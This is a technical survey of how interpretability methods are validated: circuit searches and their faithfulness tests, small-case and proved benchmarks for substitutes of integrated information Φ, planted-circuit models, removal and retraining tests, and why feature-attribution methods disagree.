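A circuit could be stable and still reveal little about a task if the same components turn up for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the names task and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

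The analysis was run twice, once with attention heads and whole layers of neurons as the components and once with single neurons. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero than when other tasks' circuits are.

| Components and method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
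|---|---|---|
| Heads and layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse was true of circuits of neurons. Part of the reason is that a whole layer of neurons does many things at once. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were layers of neurons. In the two Gemma models, such layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Dividing the model this coarsely therefore explains part of the high consistency.

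The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. At the level of heads and layers, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

Addition was an exception to the low specificity. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also found that, in five models, circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with circuits for grammar, and neither kind worked well on the other's tasks. The two studies are compatible because they ran different tests. Removing a layer that every task needs damages them all, but a circuit that contains that layer may still be unable to perform a different task.

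Researchers also choose what counts as one task, and a single circuit for addition would average over differences between its subtasks. Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand and compared their edge scores by rank correlation. At a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

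### How the test affects faithfulness

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers run the model while ablating everything outside the circuit, that is, replacing those components' outputs with values that carry no information about the prompt. These can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from another prompt. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt and later layers depend on that constant. Setting it to zero disrupts those layers, so the circuit fails unless it includes the component. Using an average or a value from another prompt keeps the output at 5, so the circuit works without the component.

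Chen, Jin and colleagues measured the difference by running ACDC on the names task with the same threshold but different orders of heads. With donor values, the circuits had 353 edges on average and an accuracy of 91%. With zeros, they had 2,195 edges and an accuracy of 88%. Of the edges found in at least one run, 29% appeared in every run with donor values, compared with 4% with zeros.

Testing edges can also give a different result from testing nodes. Suppose component A raises the score by 2 through component B and lowers it by 1 through component C, so the full model scores 1. A circuit of all three nodes also scores 1 and looks perfectly faithful. A circuit of edges can leave out the connection from A to C and score 2, which makes it better at the task than the full model but less faithful to it.

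The circuit a search returns also depends on the metric used to compare it with the model. Many studies compare average scores. If the model scores 2 on every prompt, a circuit that scores 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would pass this test. Comparing the full probability distributions over all tokens is stricter. When Chen, Jin and colleagues trained masks with Edge Pruning to match the full distribution on the names task, the overlap between any two runs was at least 0.34. Training the masks only to choose the right name lowered the minimum overlap to 0.06, although accuracy rose from 97% to 99%. The stricter objective leaves less freedom in the choice of edges, but the resulting circuits also include edges that affect only irrelevant words.

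In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that standard measures of a circuit's quality are sensitive to the details of the test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks and gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. Researchers were still using it in 2026, and Li and Subramani took one of their tasks from it. A shared test makes scores comparable, but researchers still have to decide whether its ablation and metric fit their question.

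### Several valid circuits for one behaviour

With unlimited computation, a search could test every set of components against a fixed definition of success, and many sets might pass. Two methods could then report different sets and both be correct.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran such a search on networks small enough to enumerate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

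These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because adding an idle neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Still, the paper reports that preferring the sparsest circuits didn't single out one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, so networks with less spare capacity may have fewer.

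*All Circuits Lead to Rome* extends the argument to pretrained language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues trained one mask on the names task in GPT-2, then a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each was 100% accurate with all other edges set to zero. The paper's explanation is that, if edges contribute additively to the output, there are so many possible subsets that many have nearly the same sum. Forty edges, for example, have about 138 billion subsets of twenty. Small differences between the sums don't change the model's answer as long as the right answer leads by a clear margin.

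The evidence for independent mechanisms is weaker than it appears from these figures. Deleting the first circuit from the full model lowered its accuracy to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working, unless the remaining edges interfered. The two circuits also share 96 edges, about twice the roughly 46 that two random circuits of these sizes would share.

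Twenty such circuits had 11 edges in common, whereas twenty random ones would almost certainly have none. Those 11 edges alone achieved more than 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 87%. These are the same three edges whose removal in pairs was so damaging. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three, their search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they divided the task into two groups by the order of the names, the search did find good circuits without the three edges. No single edge of the three is indispensable, but the task as a whole seems to rely on this small core, along with many edges that others can replace.

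One reply to such results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic view that a circuit is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. It also considers stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component left out. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose including all interchangeable edges and labelling them as such. That would remove the arbitrary choice between the two heads in the earlier example but make circuits larger.

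Whether several valid circuits are a problem depends on the claim. A developer who wants to disable a behaviour needs a necessary set, and finding one sufficient circuit isn't enough, because another may remain. The minimum size of a sufficient circuit is a single number, even if many circuits have that size. For a fixed model and test, two searches can therefore return different circuits that are both sufficient, but if they return different minimum sizes, at least one of those sizes is wrong.

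## Testing a substitute against known answers and fresh interventions

When computing the exact value is infeasible, researchers usually judge a substitute by testing it on systems small enough for exact computation, and then apply it to larger ones.

### The argument from small cases

This procedure relies on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The substitute matches the target in small systems, where researchers can compute both.
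2. The relation between the two stays the same in the larger systems of interest.
3. Therefore the substitute is trustworthy in the larger systems.

A small-case test supports only the first premise, and even a perfect match on small cases can fail on larger ones. For example, suppose points on a circle are joined in pairs by straight lines, with every pair joined and no three lines crossing at one point. The number of regions inside the circle doubles with each added point up to five points, giving 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. But six points give 31 regions, and twenty give 5,036, about a hundredth of the 524,288 that continued doubling would give.

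The best support for the second premise is a derivation that covers every size, such as the proof that the Newton step's error shrinks as a dataset grows. Without one, researchers can check whether the error stays stable as the small systems get larger, and whether the small systems have the same kind of parts, wiring and noise as the large ones. These checks provide weaker evidence, because a factor with no effect in a system of six units may still matter in one of sixty.

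### Networks of three to six units

Nilsen and colleagues ran a small-case test for version 3.0 of Φ on 2,032 randomly generated networks of three to six units, most with four or five. A unit switched on when its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory ones. They calculated exact Φ for 61,224 states and recorded the highest value for each network.

The first four substitutes in the table are shortcuts within the exact calculation, and the others are measures that take less computation. The figures are linear correlations for the shortcuts and rank correlations for the rest.

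| Substitute | Correlation with peak Φ |
|---|---|
| Try only cuts that separate a single unit | 0.999 |
| Assume that a cut creates no new concepts | 0.999 |
| Drop units that lack inputs or outputs or never change, and keep the rest as the system | 0.987 |
| Treat the whole network as the system | 0.977 |
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.827 |
| Decoder-based integrated information | 0.816 |
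| Compressibility of the recorded activity | 0.722 |
| Variance of the units' activity | 0.718 |
| Entropy of the recorded states | 0.711 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | 0.306 |

The shortcuts also tracked Φ in individual states, with correlations of 0.94 or more. However, they still need the full table of transition probabilities, and their running time grows exponentially, so they extend the range of feasible systems only slightly. The correlations also don't reveal a systematic error. When the whole network was used in place of the system with the highest Φ, the fitted line gave a value of about 0.73 for a network whose true peak was 1.

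The measures based on recordings take less computation, but they give one number per network rather than one for each state. Most of them were better at identifying low Φ than high Φ. A low score usually meant a low peak Φ, but networks with high scores had widely varying peaks. For example, a network that can reach only a few states can't have a high Φ, but a set of unconnected units that each keep their own state can be in any state and has zero Φ.

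Much of the correlation came from two large groups of networks, those with a peak of exactly 0 and those with a peak of exactly 1, which were typically simple one-way loops. Without these groups, the correlation fell to 0.70 for reachable states and for the decoder-based measure, and to 0.62 for compressibility. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that such measures may help compare groups of networks but are unreliable for a single network.

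They call success in small systems a necessary condition for any measure used to test integrated information theory. This is reasonable, because the theory assigns Φ to small systems too, and a measure that fails there needs some other argument in its favour. A proof that the measure's error shrinks as systems grow would be one such argument. Stirling's formula for factorials, for example, is off by 8% for 1! and by 0.8% for 10!, and mathematicians have proved that its relative error keeps shrinking for larger numbers. Nobody has proved anything similar for the measures in the table, so the condition still applies to them.

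Success in small systems is not enough, though. An earlier comparison using networks of more general logic gates found lower correlations between Φ and measures of this kind, and Nilsen and colleagues think the type of network is the likely reason. If the relation changes between two kinds of small network, there is little reason to expect it to hold in a brain. The networks in Nilsen and colleagues' study also had no noise, so the test couldn't reveal the sensitivity to shared noise that distinguished the measures in Mediano and colleagues' simulations.

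### Proved values at larger sizes

A mathematical proof can supply a known answer for a system that no computer could analyse by enumeration. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, which Arnaud Mayeux published in October 2026, does this for version 4.0 of Φ. The system is a ring of N units, where N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3. Each unit switches on if an odd number of three units were on: itself and its next two neighbours. When all units are on,

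Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound exceeds 2.6 × 10⁷ at 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ at 40.

The proof counts relations, each of which adds to Φ. Every run of at least three neighbouring units is a distinction, and any group of two or more runs that share a unit in the same state forms a relation. At 20 units, the proof uses 81 runs through one unit, which form more than 10²⁴ relations, each adding at least a small known amount to Φ. A computer program, the proof assistant Lean, checked every step.

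A substitute for Φ that returns 1,000 for the ring of 20 units is therefore wrong. This test would not catch a substitute that returns 10³⁰, because the bound is only a minimum and the known maximum for systems of this size is far too large to exclude that value. The paper provides a sharper test for methods that look for the system with the highest φ_s, the quantity version 4.0 uses to choose among overlapping candidates. In this ring, φ_s is at least 4 for the whole and below 4 for every part, so a method that selects a part is wrong.

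Mayeux also explains why exact values from small systems can't replace such proofs. The structures that make Φ grow quickly may not fit into a dozen units, so designs that behave very differently at large sizes can look almost the same at small ones. The number of distinctions in this family grows only with the square of N, although Mayeux had expected Φ to grow doubly exponentially, like 2^(2^N).

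Exact values are more useful than bounds because they catch errors in both directions. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, derives them for a noisy ring of n units, each of which copies its neighbour's previous state with probability η and otherwise takes the opposite state. For η between 0.5 and 1, and with all units on,

φ_s = min{ 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

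The formula matched the standard software's results for rings of two to five units, apart from rounding errors. For 100 units and η = 0.99, it gives 0.72.

The same units can also form several separate rings, in which case φ_s for the whole is zero. But when all units are on, both arrangements have the same probability distribution over next states. If all starting states are equally likely, both also carry the same total information about their past. A substitute that depends only on these quantities can't distinguish an integrated system from one made of unconnected parts.

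Each test case is valid only for its own version of the theory. Tanabe uses a 2026 revision that caps φ_s at the uncertainty about the system's next and previous states. Mayeux's ring is deterministic, so this uncertainty is zero, and its φ_s would be zero under the revision instead of at least 4.

Researchers can also build a known answer into a large simulation. In *Information integration in large brain networks* (2019), Toker and Sommer tested a fast way of finding the minimum information partition by grouping units with correlated activity. They compared it with an exhaustive search in networks of 14 to 16 simulated oscillators. They then split networks of 50 to 300 oscillators into two disconnected halves, so they knew the correct partition. The larger test is less demanding in one respect, because a cut between disconnected halves is easier to detect than the weakest cut through a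 fully connected network.

### Models with a planted circuit

The same approach works for circuit searches. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, a layer of neurons marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. Researchers know the correct circuit from the program, so they can check whether a search finds it.

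Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping form. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model remained almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compressed model had apparently switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position, so the program no longer described exactly how the model worked. The researchers advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

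Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train new transformers to follow a known circuit. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the names task. Besides training each model to give the right answers, they impose two requirements:

1. When they replace a circuit component's activation with its value from another input, the model's output has to change just as the program's output does after the corresponding replacement.
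2. When they replace the activation of a component outside the circuit, the output has to stay the same.

Without the second requirement, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output. With it, the main models satisfied both requirements on all validation inputs.

These models resemble ordinary trained ones more closely than compiled models do. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed similarly to those of a model trained on the same task in the usual way. After the components that ACDC rejects are removed, their accuracy also follows that of ordinary models more closely than the accuracy of compiled models does. But these models are very small, and each carries out a single algorithm.

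The planted circuits may not be perfectly accurate either. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only circuit components affected the output, but when they used zeros, some components outside the circuits did too. This could mean the circuits are incomplete, or that setting activations to zero is an unreliable test.

On 16 of these models, ACDC found the true edges significantly better than plain edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. In an earlier comparison on hand-found circuits, neither ACDC nor a method that trains a mask over nodes was clearly better, but here ACDC was. However, the training left the models with unusually small gradients, which may have disadvantaged some gradient-based methods.

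Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis" and argue that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results in the largest language models. That is plausible for most failures, but a method that fails only because of small gradients might work better on an ordinary model. There is even less support for inferring that a method that succeeds on the benchmark will succeed on large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing concern that results from synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to ordinary trained transformers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which adds more cases to InterpBench, reports that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

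### Exact measurements on a random sample

The second premise is unnecessary if the known answers come from the system of interest itself. A researcher who has estimated the effects of a million neurons can patch a few hundred at random and compare the measured effects with the estimates. Because the sample is random, its errors are representative of the rest, within a margin of error that can be calculated. Kramár and colleagues use random patching to check for important components that their estimates missed. They patch the components with the largest estimates, then random subsets of the remainder, and calculate how large the remaining missed effects could be.

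Such a sample can also correct an average, as in Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few exact values with many predictions that take little compute. Suppose a gradient method estimates a head's average effect over 10,000 prompts at 0.050. On 200 randomly chosen prompts, the exact effect averages 0.012 below the estimate, so the corrected average is 0.038. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% margin of error is about 0.004. Using only the 200 exact effects, with a standard deviation of 0.10, would give a margin of 0.014. The corrected average's margin is valid however bad the gradient method is, but a poor method makes it wider.

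Random samples are less informative about rare exceptions. If none of 300 randomly chosen neurons has a large effect, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the neurons do. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that could still be more than 100. The approach also needs exact values from the real system, so it doesn't work for the Φ of a brain. It doesn't work for Shapley values with many features either, except in special cases such as tree ensembles.

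### Removing the highest-ranked parts

A removal test does not require the exact value of the target. The researcher removes the parts that a method ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the method also predicts the size of the change, the researcher can compare the prediction with the measured change.

The test should use prompts that were not used for the ranking. Suppose 1,000 components all have a true effect of zero, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.32 because it is the largest of 1,000 errors. On fresh prompts, the same component's average effect will be close to zero.

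If the estimated effects of 20 neurons add up to −2.4 but replacing all 20 activations together changes the score by only −1.1, the estimates may be wrong, or the neurons may partly substitute for each other. Patching each neuron individually would separate the two explanations. If the exact individual effects also add up to −2.4, the estimates were right, and the prediction failed because the effects are not additive.

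Even exact values can fail a removal test. The two interchangeable heads in the previous section each have a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing either one alone changes nothing. Removal tests therefore check how well a score predicts the effect of removal, which may not be what the score was designed to measure.

A more general objection is that removal creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. If someone blacks out the tenth of a photograph ranked most important, the prediction may change because those pixels mattered or because the model handles blacked-out areas badly. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) cite the further problem that one can search directly for the removal order that changes the prediction most. Such an order would get an excellent score without showing how the model uses normal pictures.

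The objection applies inside the model too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with two neurons whose normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They show that, with enough such combinations, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produced abnormal activations in practice.

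An abnormal activation is harmless if it differs from normal ones only in ways that later layers ignore, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that never operates on normal inputs. In that case, the model may behave as the researcher predicted for an unrelated reason. Grant and colleagues modified methods that learn which directions in the activations to exchange, adding a training penalty for abnormal results. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy. They present it as a first step.

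For circuits, the choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, therefore reports several complementary checks instead of a single faithfulness score.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for unnatural inputs, called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest from every image in the dataset, trained a new model on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried useful information. By this test, many popular attribution methods were no better than random selection at identifying important pixels.

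But retraining tests a different model, which may use information that the original ignored. Suppose again that two columns of data always match and the model uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first column highest. When that column is removed, the retrained model learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test.

Cai and colleagues identify another flaw, which involves features with negative scores. Suppose a large wheel appears in 30 pictures of cars and 70 of trucks. The wheel is evidence for "truck", so it gets a positive score in truck pictures and a negative one in car pictures. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, which deletes the wheel from the trucks but leaves it in the cars. A picture with a large wheel had a 30% chance of showing a car before the removal, and is certain to show one afterwards. The new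 model can therefore recognise cars by a feature that was previously evidence against them. The better a method identifies the wheel's role, the more information leaks in this way.

One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and measure how accurate a model can still be. To save computation, they retrain only the original model's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the model the scores are meant to explain.

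In Cai and colleagues' small experiments, all three gradient methods scored worse than random on ROAR when 90% of the pixels were removed. Integrated gradients consistently came first in the tests that keep the top features, as the researchers had expected from theory. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they judged the tests partly by whether the results matched the expected ranking. Their tests also fill in removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. They defend this choice by arguing that scores computed relative to one baseline shouldn't be tested with another.

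But the tests didn't always confirm their expectations. On SwinT, a transformer that classifies photographs, integrated gradients did no better than random. This may be because contributions can cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the method gives both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

Information can also leak when the outline of the missing pixels reveals what the picture showed. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes an alternative called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels to reduce this leakage. The survey also reports that popular tests, including ROAD, give inconsistent results across models, datasets and stages of training.

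Researchers still use retraining in 2026. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests of an attribution method, but note that it requires so much computation that it has been limited to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR to support a new method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. With half the pixels removed, the retrained model's accuracy fell to about 30%, well below the results for rival methods. The paper concludes that the method most accurately finds the features essential to the model's decisions, but the result more directly shows that the removed pixels carried information a newly trained model would need.

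## What agreement between methods shows

When exact values are out of reach, many researchers run several methods and trust the results on which they agree. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, is a recent example. On the German credit data, three methods gave similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking account status. The paper concludes that the explanation is less likely to be an artefact of one technique. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

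1. The methods estimate the same target.
2. Their errors are independent.
3. Methods with independent errors rarely arrive at the same wrong answer.
4. Therefore a result on which they agree is probably right.

Suppose three methods each look for the most important of ten features. Each is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, all three pick the same feature in about 34% of cases, and that feature is wrong in only about one in a thousand of those cases. If all three always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are wrong 30% of the time.

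*XALIGN* used TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP, which both compute Shapley values, and LIME, which does not. With the same value function, TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP should agree whether or not Shapley values suit the question, so their agreement is only a check on the computation.

### Three exact answers for one product

The first premise can be false even for very simple models. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), we can score each feature in three ways: by how much the output falls when the feature is removed from the full input, by how much the output rises when the feature alone is added to the baseline, and by the feature's Shapley value.

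| Score for each feature | f = x₁x₂ | f = x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the input | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Add it to the baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Every number in the table is exact. The scores for the product differ because its entire output is an interaction, meaning that it appears only when both features are present. Removing either feature eliminates all of it, adding either feature alone produces none of it, and the Shapley value divides it equally between them. The sum has no interaction, so all three scores agree.

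Agreement between methods does not show that interactions are absent. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, all three methods give x₁ a score of 1 because its two interactions cancel. Yet changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and has no effect when x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1.

### Grouping features that interact

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) showed that many explanation methods disagree because they handle interactions between features differently, and proposed explaining the model separately in regions where interactions are weaker. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) extends the analysis to features that a researcher has grouped, such as patches of pixels. It proves that interactions between groups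 cause explanation methods to disagree. These interactions also cause disagreements between faithfulness metrics, the scores researchers use to decide which method is best. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that one such metric can rank a method first while another ranks it last.

If no interactions between groups remain, a single explanation is optimal under all of these metrics. In the product example, all three methods give the group of x₁ and x₂ a score of 1.

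Laberge and Ahmad's procedure, AGREED, starts with groups that are single features or small image patches. For each group, it compares the score from removing the group with the score from adding it alone, then picks the group with the largest gap. It merges this group with the one it interacts with most strongly, and repeats. In images, only neighbouring patches can merge.

Grouping features loses detail. A score of 1 for the pair doesn't divide the credit between x₁ and x₂, and the slides by Laberge and Ahmad leave open how to interpret a group's contribution. Another question in the slides is whether an image classifier relies on context such as a fence or branches. If the procedure merges the animal and the fence into one group, the group's score doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the fence. In the extreme case, all features form one group, and every method attributes the whole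 change in output to the whole input.

Grouping also leaves other causes of disagreement in place. The model f = x₁ has no interactions, but if x₂ is a copy of x₁, interventional and conditional Shapley values still differ. The theorem therefore explains disagreements only between methods that treat absent features in the same way, so a researcher has to choose that treatment before applying it.

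### The disagreement problem

When Krishna and colleagues published their study in February 2022, there was little research on how often explanation methods disagree in practice or what people do about it. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

They then compared six methods on photographs and on the data described earlier about defendants, loan applicants and news sentences. Two of the methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, alter the input and measure how the output changes. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

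| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, neural network | Rank correlation over all features | Negative for multiple inputs in 10 of 15 pairs of methods |
| News sentences | Share of the top 11 words with the same rank in both lists | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs, divided into regions | Rank correlation of LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Rank correlation of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

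Some of these measures of agreement need a reference point. The result for news sentences may overstate the disagreement, because if one method puts a new word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down and the share of words in matching positions falls to zero. Conversely, overlap among the top five features is easy to achieve when there are only seven, since two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

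Sampling error explains little of the disagreement on the defendants' data. Kernel SHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions, so its values were exact, and the other sampling methods used enough samples that more would not have changed the results much.

Differences in target explain much more of the disagreement. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Logistic regression shows why. In this model, where feature i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, the first pair ranks features by the size of wᵢ, and the second, with a baseline of zero, ranks them by the size of wᵢxᵢ. A feature with weight 2 and value 0.1 ranks above one with weight 0.5 and value 3 in the first ranking but below it in the second. The first ranking shows which feature the output is most sensitive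 to, and the second shows which contributes most relative to the zero baseline.

In a separate user study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68% of cases, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, though Krishna and colleagues had chosen the pairs to show various levels of agreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons for these choices concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were based on intuition about which features should matter, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

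Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86%, for those who used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, therefore represents twelve people. These answers are good evidence that no standard procedure existed, but they give only a rough estimate of how common each response was.

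*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) later measured disagreement for models that summarise text and tested whether explaining a text in segments would reduce it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) varied the model instead of the method and found that different kinds of model can make matching predictions but get different attributions. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that nobody should expect methods to agree, because they have different mathematical objectives. These studies and the work on interactions explain much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues described, so a user can often resolve it by deciding which quantity they need.

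### Errors in the same direction

Even methods that estimate the same quantity can agree on a wrong value. Suppose a feature's true score is 0.5, and three estimators each overstate it by 0.3 on average, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average is centred on 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.06. A researcher who judged accuracy by the spread would report 0.80 ± 0.11 (about two standard deviations), which excludes the true value. Averaging a hundred such estimators would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01, but the result would still be centred 0.3 too high.

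The general formula, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces to Ueda and Nakano in 1996, divides the expected squared error of an average of M estimates into three parts:

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Here the bias and variance are averages over the estimates, and the covariance is an average over pairs of estimates. Adding estimates reduces only the variance's contribution. The covariance measures how far the random errors move together, and its contribution grows slightly with M, the number of estimates.

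Methods that use the same shortcut are likely to share biases. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output has risen by 0.993 from the baseline, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1. The gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0.034, so they agree exactly but miss nearly all of the change. Errors can also be shared across components. In attribution patching, for example, the errors for many neurons on one prompt have the same sign.

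Comparing methods can reveal some biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) points out that if all bias came from the model, every method would show the same bias on that model. The methods show different biases, so at least some of them add their own. But comparing them can't reveal a bias they all share, which is the kind that makes agreement misleading.

### Averaging explanations

Some researchers respond to disagreement by averaging the explanations. Krogh and Vedelsby published an identity in 1994 that shows how much this can help, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to forecasts. The squared error of an average equals the mean squared error of its members minus their variance. If the truth is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean squared error is 0.097 and the variance is 0.007, so the squared error of the average is 0.090. This is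 slightly lower than the mean squared error of the estimates, but higher than that of the best estimate, 0.7, which is 0.04.

The identity implies that averaging helps more when methods disagree more, but only if they all estimate the same true value. For the product of three features, removal gives each feature 1, addition gives 0 and the Shapley value gives 1/3. Their average is 4/9, which matches none of the three targets.

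*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights for averaging feature attributions to optimise a stated property, such as robustness to small changes in the input, and gives a guarantee on how close they come to the best possible weights. The guarantee covers only that property, so an explanation can become more robust without getting closer to, say, the exact Shapley values.

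In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested when combining explanations helps. They applied ten attribution methods to image classifiers and combined the results by simple averaging and by four voting rules. The theory behind the voting rules assumes that the rankings are independent and scatter around a true ranking, and that larger departures from it are exponentially less likely. Xu and colleagues note that explanations of a single model are never independent.

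One of their tests masks the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image, and lower scores are better. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, the best single method scored 0.34, simple averaging 0.37 and the voting rules 0.35 to 0.39. When they kept only explanations that fitted the assumed pattern of scatter, the voting rules scored 0.30 to 0.32. But on a related measure of whether predictions changed, where lower is also better, the filtered votes did worse than the best single method, scoring 0.37 to 0.43 against 0.34.

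The true ranking is unknown, so the filter measures each explanation's distance from the combined ranking. If the explanations all erred in the same way, they would lie close to the combined ranking and pass the filter. Some of the improvement may also come from discarding poor methods. Xu and colleagues found that training models on separate parts of the data made no meaningful difference, but separate training only makes the models more independent and does not remove biases that the explanation methods share.

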